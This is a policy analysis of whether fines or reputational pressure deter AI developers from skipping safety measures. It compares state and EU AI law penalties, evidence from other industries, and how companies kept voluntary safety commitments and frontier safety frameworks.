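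The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. SB 53 partly addresses such gaps by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions, with the aim that "large" should mean "well-resourced". A company funded by investment rather than sales might fit that description, but the legislature would have to change the law to cover it.

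### The position of smaller developers

Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have duties under SB 53, but its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The smaller developers must publish a basic report with each new model, including details such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up with $100 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but would not risk the $1 million fine. The fines in New York and Illinois also apply only to large developers.

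Other laws may fill part of this gap. SB 53 preserves existing remedies, and California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek court orders and modest fines for unlawful business practices. Nobody has tested in court whether a small developer's breach of SB 53 counts as such a practice.

Small companies do not get the same exemption in Europe. Article 99 of the AI Act sets a lower cap on fines for small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of a percentage and a fixed sum. The cap applies only to fines under that article, which deals mainly with AI systems, the finished products built on models. Article 101, which governs fines on providers of general-purpose models, had no equivalent cap when the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

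The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the package extended several concessions for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the usual size limit. The European Commission's original proposal extended Article 99's lower cap on fines to these companies but did not add a lower cap to Article 101. The final law probably also left small model providers under the higher cap, though negotiators could have changed this.

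For a model provider with €20 million in turnover, 3% of turnover is €600,000, but the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million, 25 times as much. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of a violation and keep the fine proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum on such a company for a minor failure.

### What the fines amount to

The table compares the maximum fines for three companies, in dollars for California and euros for the EU. The middle company's revenue is just above California's threshold.

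| Yearly revenue | SB 53 maximum | Share of revenue | Article 101 maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | None | None | €15 million | 75% |
| 500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | €15 million | 3% |
| 20 billion | $1 million | 0.005% | €600 million | 3% |

Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold, and this share shrinks as the company grows. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of revenue for every company with revenue above €500 million, and below that the share rises steeply as revenue falls. The EU maximum is therefore a greater burden on small developers than on large ones, but under SB 53 developers below the threshold can't be fined.

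It is more useful to compare a penalty with the cost of complying. Safety testing can delay a release, and the delay may cost far more than the tests themselves. Suppose a new model raises a company's yearly revenue by 10%, half of the extra revenue goes to running the model, and the extra sales lost on each day of delay are never recovered.

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the model brings in an extra $1 billion a year after costs, or about $2.7 million a day. The largest fine under SB 53 for one violation is $1 million, which the model brings in after about nine hours. The company would gain roughly $77 million by skipping a four-week test, so the fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay.

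For a company with $500 million in revenue, a day's delay costs about $68,000, so the same fine equals about 15 days of delay. The four-week test costs $1.9 million in delay, only about twice the fine. From 2028, one release could violate the laws of California, New York and Illinois at once. Three first-violation fines would total $3 million, enough to deter this company if it thought the chance of paying all three was above 64%. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, $3 million is 4% of what it would save by skipping the test.

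The European maximum fine is much larger. With the same assumptions in euros, a company with €20 billion in revenue gains about €77 million by skipping the test and risks a €600 million fine. The fine deters the company if the chance of paying the full amount exceeds about 13%. This threshold is the same for a company with €500 million in revenue, because the fine and the cost of delay are each a fixed share of revenue at both sizes. For a company with €20 million in revenue, the threshold is about 0.5%, assuming the company could pay.

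These results depend heavily on the assumption about lost sales. If customers wait, and the model then sells for as long as it would have anyway, the $20 billion company loses only the use of its money during the delay. At 10% interest, that loss is about $270,000 a day, or nearly $8 million over four weeks. A developer that can run tests alongside other work also saves less by skipping them. But a company racing a rival for long contracts could lose far more than a few weeks of sales. In all of these cases, a single $1 million fine is still less than a four-week delay would cost the largest developers.

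### Penalties that are not fines

A court can issue an injunction, which orders a company to stop doing something or to take a specified step. An injunction can delay a release, and a company that disobeys it risks further penalties for contempt. On the assumptions above, an order delaying a model by four weeks would cost the $20 billion company about 77 times the maximum SB 53 fine. A court can also grant a temporary order before the case is over, while the company still has something to gain from the release. An order can prevent an accident even if the company could not have paid for the damage.

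SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, but its whistleblower protections bind every frontier developer, including those too small to face the civil penalty. They cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If there is reasonable cause to believe the developer has retaliated, the court must grant an appropriate injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

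These orders protect an employee's position but do not stop a model's release. They still matter for deterrence because they make it more likely that someone will report a skipped test. To stop a release, an attorney general would need another legal basis, such as a law against deceiving consumers.

Surrender of profits means the company gives up what it earned by breaking the rule. The amount grows with the gain, so a large developer can't treat it as a small fixed charge. But by itself it deters too little. If Tarn has a 10% chance of surrendering the $1 million it saved, it expects to keep $900,000. The authority would have to add a penalty to make up for the violations it never discovers.

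An authority would also find it hard to work out how much of a model's profit came from skipping one test. None of the four penalty provisions in the table includes surrender of profits, so an authority would have to seek it under other laws. American regulators have sometimes taken away the product instead. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had misled users about face recognition. Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the models it had built with users' photos. The same remedy against a frontier developer could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

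Exclusion from a market can also cost more than a fine. According to Mondaq, the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model, require corrections and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Suppose a developer with €20 billion in annual revenue earns a fifth of it in the EU and keeps half of that EU revenue after costs. If a restriction stopped all these sales, the developer would lose about €5.5 million a day, and after about 110 days its losses would exceed the €600 million maximum fine.

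A developer with €20 million in revenue and the same share of sales in Europe would lose €2 million a year if it were excluded from the European market, so the maximum fine of €15 million equals seven and a half years of exclusion. A company this size might fear the fine more than exclusion, while the reverse might be true of a large competitor.

The threat of a restriction also has to be believable. Restricting a model that thousands of European businesses have built into their software would hurt those businesses too, so the AI Office would face pressure not to do it. A little-known start-up has fewer customers who would complain on its behalf. The largest developers may therefore have the least reason to expect a restriction, even if they would lose the most from one.

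From January 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which includes the developer's ownership and contact details. The stated penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges for running the scheme. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a full year of daily penalties would come to about 0.002% of revenue. The daily penalty also refers to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term missing from New York's definitions, so a developer could contest the penalty there.

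An investigation burdens a developer before anyone has proved a violation. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and by 29 August it had sent its first binding information requests to model providers. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing such a request is itself grounds for a fine.

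The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety requests, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Customers and journalists therefore had little basis for pressing any particular company, and the immediate pressure was almost entirely legal.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office further powers, which CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists as on-site inspections, binding commitments from companies and penalty payments that recur until a company complies. According to Mondaq, the inspections apply to AI systems for which the Office is solely responsible, including products that a developer builds on its own model. For the underlying model, the Office relies on information requests and its own evaluations.

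Answering a regulator's questions takes staff time, and the amount depends more on the questions than on the size of the company. A reply that occupies five people for two months takes up 10% of the workforce at a developer with 50 employees during that time, and 0.1% at one with 5,000. The people who know the answers are often the ones who run the safety tests, so a small developer may have to postpone some testing while they reply.

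The cost of an investigation deters violations only if violators are more likely than compliant developers to be investigated. A whistleblower's report or a complaint from a business using the model can direct investigators to violators, and the AI Act gives such businesses a formal right to complain. If the AI Office questions every major developer regardless of conduct, the cost works more like a tax, although a company that has done its tests and kept the records will spend less on answering.

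## What other industries show when the two pressures are compared

Authorities have fined or publicly shamed very few AI developers, so nobody can measure how such companies usually respond. Banks, factories and water utilities have faced both pressures thousands of times, and researchers can study the effects in their share prices, inspection reports and pollution data. Those records suggest that a company's reputation suffers much more when it has harmed people who deal with it than when it has harmed strangers.

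### What getting caught costs a company

Researchers can estimate reputational loss from share prices. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measure how far the price falls below that path in the days around the bad news. They subtract the fine and any compensation from the resulting loss in market value and treat the remainder as reputational loss, on the view that investors expect customers and lenders to offer the company worse terms.

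In the United States, news of an investigation, the charges, the penalty and the lawsuits that follow can come out over several years, which makes the fall in a company's share price hard to measure. Britain's financial regulator used to make no public statement until it had finished a case, when it announced the offence and the penalty together. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) used these announcements to measure the fall in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*. They began with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011 and excluded those about individuals and unlisted companies, as well as cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else could have moved the share price. This left 40 cases. The table gives the averages as percentages of the companies' market value.

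| Who was harmed | Change in value over three days | Fine | Compensation | Change left after subtracting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors (26 cases) | −2.62 | 0.13 | 0.18 | −2.31 |
| Third parties (14 cases) | +0.24 | 0.19 | 0 | +0.43 |
| All 40 cases | −1.68 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −1.41 |

At these averages, a company worth £10 billion that had mis-sold products to customers would pay a fine of £13 million and compensation of £18 million, and lose a further £231 million in market value. If it had broken money-laundering rules instead, it would pay £19 million and its shares would not fall.

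Armour and colleagues summarise their result as a reputational loss about nine times the size of the penalty, but that ratio counts only fines. When compensation is added to the fines, their figures give a ratio of about five.

The estimate of zero reputational loss in third-party cases is uncertain. With only 14 cases, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the data are compatible with a true loss of nearly 2%. The result held when Armour and colleagues put back cases they had excluded, which raised the number of third-party cases to 23. But half of the original 14 were failures to report transactions properly. It is hard to name anyone those failures hurt, and investors may have ignored them because they were dull.

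Pollution is a better test, because it harms people who may never have bought anything from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, compared the fall in polluters' market value with the fines, damages and clean-up costs they had to pay. The two were similar, and companies with larger legal penalties lost more value. Karpoff and colleagues concluded that the law is the main discipline on polluters and that reputation adds little.

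According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, the paper's sample covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with penalty data for 148 of them. When the first news of a violation was not a settlement, about a fifth of the loss in value remained after subtracting legal costs, and that remainder was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier work by some of the same researchers attributed over 90% of the loss to reputation when the offence was fraud against people who traded with the company.

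The sample is limited because it came from one newspaper, which presumably skipped the dull cases, and ended before social media and before most investors asked about the environment. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) partly addressed these limits in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* by repeating the study with newer data. Share prices fell less than before, and the average reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them, so legal pressure, the stronger of the two, had probably weakened.

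The evidence on third-party harm is therefore consistent across two industries, two countries and two kinds of offence. Companies that harm customers or investors suffer a large reputational loss on top of the legal penalty, while those that harm third parties lose mostly what the law takes from them. A VoxEU column about the British study concludes that regulators should set much higher penalties for harm to third parties, since nothing else will make up for the missing reputational loss.

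However, share prices measure only what investors expect. A factory manager may react to bad publicity that no shareholder notices, so looking directly at conduct is also useful.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, has long fined employers for hazards such as missing guardrails. In 2009 it adopted a policy that one of its directors called "regulation by shaming". It told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection exceeded $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others.

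*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but is much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector, near those fined just above the cutoff and near those fined just below it. Since the fines were almost the same, any difference should come from the publicity.

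Johnson's *Online Appendix* sets out the calculation in two steps. Workplaces within 5 kilometres of a facility just above the cutoff had 0.40 fewer violations at their next inspections than those near a facility just below it. But regional offices applied the rule loosely, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If the press releases explain the whole difference, each one prevented 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.7, violations per inspection, a 73% reduction from the average of 2.3.

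That estimate has a wide margin of error, and a fall of only about a fifth would also fit the data. The evidence that there was some effect is much stronger. Johnson's working-paper version of *Regulation by Shaming* (2017) reports no effect at invented cutoffs at other amounts, or at the $40,000 line before 2009 in regions that weren't yet using it. Workplaces in other sectors did not improve, however close they were. Serious accidents also fell, which suggests that employers removed hazards rather than just getting better at pleasing inspectors.

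Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The working paper put the figure at 40 or more, counting only inspected workplaces within 5 kilometres. Both estimates favour publicity, but they compare it with fairly weak enforcement. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, and the average inspection led to about $4,600 in penalties. Publicity might add less where fines are frequent and large.

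The press releases also depended on legal powers, because an inspector had to enter the building, find the hazard and impose a fine before there was anything to publish. Johnson's result is about publicity added to enforcement, so it can't show what publicity would do without enforcement.

The neighbours may have improved because they feared bad publicity themselves, or because the story reminded them that inspectors exist. Johnson favours the first explanation. If managers had used the stories as a guide to what inspectors were looking for, they would have fixed mainly the hazards named in them, but other violations fell by just as much. The publicised facilities also seem to have improved, even though the stories taught them nothing new about being fined. The evidence for their improvement is weak, because the sample was small and the improvement was not statistically significant in the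 inspections that OSHA had planned in advance.

The strongest evidence comes from comparing counties by how many workplaces had a labour union. A press release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection at nearby workplaces in counties where many had a union, but none in counties where few did. Employers apparently feared what their workers would do with the information, and made no changes where workers could do little with it.

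A missing guardrail endangers the company's own workers, who see the hazard every day and can demand better conditions or quit. Johnson's result therefore fits the share-price studies quite well, since in both cases publicity hurts a company through the reactions of people it deals with.

### When publicity protected strangers

Publicity has sometimes helped people with no such power over the company. Ohio required factories and other polluters to put up signs at every outfall, the point where waste water enters a river or lake. *Does mandatory labeling of outfall points influence pollution and compliance?* compares what these sites discharged with an estimate of what they would have discharged without the requirement. Violations fell by about a third and discharges by about 8%.

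This suggests that reputational pressure can help third parties, since the people who fish below an outfall are rarely the factory's customers. But they live nearby, can see from the sign whom to blame, and can complain to an environmental agency that already has the power to act. Some of the apparent neighbourhood pressure may therefore be legal pressure aided by better information.

Ratings have also changed how companies treat people they do no business with. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred American companies that an agency scored on their environmental record for ethical investors. The agency had widened its coverage, so many companies received a first score for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Those that scored badly then improved more on toxic emissions than companies with better scores or none.

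The improvement was greatest where it was cheap and where the industry was already heavily regulated. Companies tend to improve after an unusually bad spell anyway, and the emissions data were self-reported, so the ratings may explain only part of the improvement. Even so, this is better evidence than anything available on AI ratings, because the outcome was pollution rather than how much companies disclosed about themselves.

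### Promises without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that its members had to adopt. Because the whole industry had a reputation to repair, the program should be a good test of whether shared embarrassment can make companies behave better.

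In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tracked the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. They found no sign that the code sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined had been dirtier to begin with, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's good name than for its practices.

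Because companies chose whether to belong to the association, King and Lenox could not know how members would have behaved without the code. They might have done even worse. But the study does undermine the assumption that signing a code indicates good conduct. A buyer who preferred members to non-members in 1995 would, on average, have picked companies that were cleaning up more slowly.

Some companies do keep promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to auditing themselves and reporting their violations to the government. Those sites were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through, although self-policing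 would have been most useful there.

Short and Toffel also found that companies kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. This suggests that more legal pressure doesn't always help. A company that volunteers may intend to follow through, while one that signs only to placate a regulator has achieved its aim once it has signed. But companies choose when to volunteer, so those that did so without a threat may already have been more conscientious.

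Inspections also seem to need penalties behind them. Shimshack and Ward (2005), as summarised by Johnson, found that when an environmental inspection ended in a fine, violations dropped substantially across the whole state, apparently because other companies were watching how the regulator responded to violations. Inspections without a fine had no detectable effect on other sites.

### Large and small companies

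For *Motivating Management* (2005), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers of large chemical plants and small electroplating shops, which coat metal parts and produce toxic waste. The smaller companies worried much more about inspections and fines. The large chemical companies often did more than the law required, and said they did so to manage risk and protect their "social license to operate", meaning the tolerance of neighbours, politicians and the public.

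Few managers in either group had calculated an expected penalty. Their main legal motive was a general sense that inspectors were around and offenders got caught. Almost half also said they complied because it was the right thing to do.

The interviews have two weaknesses. Managers may give the reasons that sound best, and a large company has more practice at this than a shop with 20 employees. Company size also varied with industry. A chemical plant is more dangerous and conspicuous than an electroplating shop, so the managers' answers may reflect visibility as much as size.

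Johnson also describes a related survey of 233 manufacturers, in which managers who could recall more penalties against other companies were more likely to have improved their own environmental performance. The causation could run the other way, since managers already working on pollution may pay more attention to news about it.

The share-price evidence on size is weak and, if anything, points in the opposite direction. In the British financial cases, larger companies lost a smaller share of their value to reputational damage, perhaps because investors already knew more about them. But the pattern disappeared when Armour and colleagues handled extreme values differently. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier working paper on pollution, found that legal penalties had no significant relation to company size and were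 very hard to predict from anything else. Managers at both large and small companies would therefore have struggled to estimate the penalty they could expect.

From the late 1990s, American water utilities had to tell customers each year about any violations of drinking water standards. Utilities serving more than 10,000 people had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) compared 517 Massachusetts utilities from 1990 to 2003. It estimated that the mailing rule cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

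Customers can evidently put pressure on a water utility even though they can't switch to another one. Many of these utilities belong to local governments, which answer to voters. But the study does not show that large utilities are more sensitive to embarrassment, because the law exposed them to more of it. A small utility might have reacted just as strongly if every household it served had received a report.

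### How far the findings carry over to AI developers

The third-party result probably applies to the offences that AI laws punish now. Like the British reporting failures, a skipped test or a late incident report is abstract and technical, and has no identifiable victim. Reputational damage is unlikely to add much to the legal penalty unless customers take the lapse as a warning about their own safety.

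The same result should not be extended to an actual catastrophe. Johnson notes that BP's fuel sales and margins dropped within weeks of its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. Most of BP's motorists had suffered no harm themselves, but they could easily switch to another petrol station. Customers might well react strongly to an AI disaster on that scale, and a developer that expects that reaction has a reason for caution. But the reaction would come after the damage, and executives who think a disaster very unlikely may give it little weight when deciding whether to delay a release.

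Nobody can apply the British or American percentages to the leading AI developers, because the method requires a daily share price that mainly reflects the AI business. Outsiders mainly learn a private developer's value when it raises money, which may be months and several new models after a scandal. The British study is much better evidence about who has to be harmed for reputation to matter than about how much a developer would lose.

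Johnson's estimates of 73% and 210 inspections do not transfer to frontier AI developers either. They rest on thousands of inspections of workplaces that had many similar neighbours and had to follow the same fixed rules. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, each with its own safety framework, and some rewrite theirs several times a year. Nobody could therefore count breaches of these frameworks over three years the way inspectors could count missing guardrails from 2009 to 2012.

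News of an official finding may spread more easily among AI developers because there are so few of them. OSHA needed local newspapers to carry the news from one workplace to the next, but AI developers watch each other constantly and would all hear of a finding against one of them within hours. Whether it would change their behaviour depends on whether somebody could use the information against them. AI researchers rarely have unions, but many could easily find another job, which gives them similar leverage. Unlike workers who complain about a missing guardrail, however, researchers who complain about a skipped bioweapons test are mostly protecting strangers rather than themselves.

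Responsible Care is the closest historical parallel to the voluntary AI frameworks. In both cases, companies with a shared image problem published general promises, and nobody had the power to punish those that broke them. The lesson that joining says little about conduct applies to AI better than most, because it doesn't depend on share prices or a large sample of AI companies. Tarn Labs, the invented developer that published a framework and went on testing half of its models, illustrates the same gap between promises and conduct. Such gaps are harder to detect in AI. King and Lenox could find that Responsible Care members were lagging because American chemical plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, but no comparable figure exists for the danger of a model.

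Short and Toffel found that companies keep their promises when regulators inspect them closely. This plausibly also applies to AI, because the effect depends on a regulator seeing what a company does rather than on what the company makes. The new state laws let an attorney general sue but create little routine inspection, so for now developers face only a weak form of that scrutiny.

The findings on company size apply least well to frontier AI. An electroplating shop has thin profits, a familiar local inspector and no public profile, while a small frontier developer may have billions of dollars from investors, famous founders and a strong wish to be noticed. The small developer also isn't subject to the main fines under the American state laws, so it would have little reason to share the fear of penalties that Gunningham and colleagues found in small companies.

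## What developers did while no legal penalty applied

The White House announced AI companies' first joint safety commitments in July 2023. No AI-specific law could punish companies for breaking their safety promises until January 2026, when California gained the power to fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. The period between these dates is the closest thing to a test of reputational pressure without a legal penalty.

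Developers still faced the threat of law throughout this period, however. The companies told the White House they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House promised "decisive action" in the meantime. In 2024 the EU adopted its AI Act, and California's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. Where developers behaved well, fear of such laws may have been part of the reason. Their failures are easier to interpret, because if public attention and the threat of law together did not get companies to keep a promise, public attention alone probably wouldn't have either.

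### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined the next year. The companies promised to have people attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, report publicly on their models, study AI's harm to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House set up no system for checking whether they kept these promises.

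In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator that a document showed the company had met. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

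The average score was 53%. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83%), while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, earned four (13%).

Companies did best on disclosures that help sell a model. All 16 described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitment, and only they had agreements giving the government's AI Safety Institute access to their models.

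The 16 companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. Each could earn three points, and together they earned about eight of the 48 available, or 17%. Eleven earned none. Only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal the weights.

These scores may understate what companies did. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A developer has strong commercial reasons to guard its weights, so some of the eleven almost certainly had protections they did not describe. Describing those protections in detail could help an attacker. Meta released the weights of its main models, which left it less to protect, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But Wang and colleagues point out that each of the three security indicators was publicly satisfied by at least one company, so the others could probably have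 disclosed more without much danger.

Scores based on public evidence can also overstate what a company has done. Half of the signatories made no models that produce images or sound, so they received all four points for labelling such output without doing anything. By comparison, Apple's total score was four points. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a government consortium, though it is unclear whether they shared any information on risks there. Wang and colleagues credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them, so Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

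The larger problem is that the study didn't measure what companies were doing before they made the commitments, so it can't show how much the commitments changed. OpenAI, for example, had outsiders red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, months before it made any commitments to the White House. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores show how much of each commitment companies could document, which is a rough measure of adherence. They also show that more than a year of publicity had not led most signatories to demonstrate that they protected their model weights.

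### The Seoul promise to publish

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Four more joined later. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its models, set thresholds beyond which the risk would be intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the threshold. The companies were to publish frameworks covering all this by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

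Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and the South Korean company Naver had frameworks before 2025 began. Meta's is dated 3 February, a week before the summit, and Google DeepMind issued a revision of its own the next day. Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 also published theirs around the deadline. xAI produced only a draft, which it did not finalise until August. Nvidia had published its framework by March, completing METR's list of twelve companies.

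Eight signatories are missing from that list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. METR still counted twelve frameworks at the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline. In the summer of 2026, the AI Safety Index found that Mistral still had none. Frameworks that appeared later in 2026 are poor evidence about the effect of reputational pressure, because by then California law required large frontier developers to publish one.

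So many companies finished their frameworks in the same fortnight that they probably had a common reason. The Paris summit gave them a fixed date, an audience of heads of government and a promise that any journalist could check by looking for a document. Conditions for reputational pressure are rarely this favourable. Even then, the threat of law probably helped, since the EU was drafting a code of practice that would call for similar frameworks.

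The eight missing companies suffered no obvious loss from not publishing. One of them, IBM, was among the highest scorers in the 2025 transparency ratings, so a company can evidently have a good reputation for openness without being listed among those that kept this promise.

Some companies also published frameworks that omitted part of what they had agreed to in Seoul. The four whose frameworks had no conditions for halting development met the deadline, or came close to it, but left out the costliest commitment.

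### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much the same twelve companies' documents committed them to do. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

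They also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. Suppose one company scores 80% for its danger thresholds and 0% for its audits, while another scores 0% for thresholds and 60% for audits. With equal weights, they score 40% and 30% overall, but a company that matched the first on thresholds and the second on audits would score 70%. Across all 65 criteria, this combined score was 54%, three times the median.

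| Part of the framework | Median | Best practices combined | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% | 55 |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 |

The differences between these rows matter more than the totals. Low scores for risk analysis are partly a scientific problem, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a model will help to cause a pandemic. But the widest gap is in internal oversight, where companies had the least excuse. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint a senior risk officer or to have its internal auditors check safety decisions, as banks have done for decades. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described something close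 to a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the twelve companies qualified serious steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Vague wording protects a company's reputation as well as its freedom to act, because an outsider can't easily show that the company broke a promise to do what it considered appropriate.

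The benchmark is open to dispute. SaferAI's own researchers helped write the proposal that the criteria came from, and a company might reasonably argue that paperwork designed for reactor operators doesn't suit AI developers. A careful company that writes little can also score poorly, as it can on the AI Safety Index. The 54% also doesn't show that any one company could afford all the practices it includes. Each developer may have chosen the practices that were cheapest for it, and a company adopting all of them would also have to pay for the ones it finds expensive.

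Half of the companies covered all nine of METR's elements, but the median score on SaferAI's scale was 18%, because METR's count gives vague clauses full credit. Public pressure may have influenced which topics companies covered but done little to strengthen their commitments, because most outsiders read little more than the table of contents.

### Four promises to hold back

The hardest test of a framework is its promise not to train or release a model until its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all rewritten this promise, three of them most recently in 2026, after California's law took effect. Anthropic's version still counts as voluntary because the company meets its legal duties through a separate document. Google uses one framework for both its voluntary commitments and its legal duties, so legal pressure may have influenced the text.

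Anthropic's earlier policy required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a danger threshold, whatever other companies were doing. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following by itself.

Anthropic's remaining promise to delay covers "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

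Neither delay promise applies in a close race in which one competitor is careless, or when Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It also writes that a race against poorly protected competitors has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The promises would not apply in such a race, even though the prospect of one prompted the rewrite.

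OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it became willing to release "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The change was smaller than it sounds because the 2023 limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if it thought its safeguards worked.

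More important, a new clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

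Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and a competitor's stop 60%. If OpenAI judged that the competitor had already made most of the danger unavoidable, the clause would let OpenAI drop to 61%, just above the competitor's level. OpenAI's promise to announce the change is a real safeguard because it lets critics object. But OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the conditions are met, though the board can reverse its decision.

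When OpenAI revised its framework, it retained a commitment to halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also removed mass persuasion from the framework, leaving that risk to its rules on political use and its monitoring of misuse.

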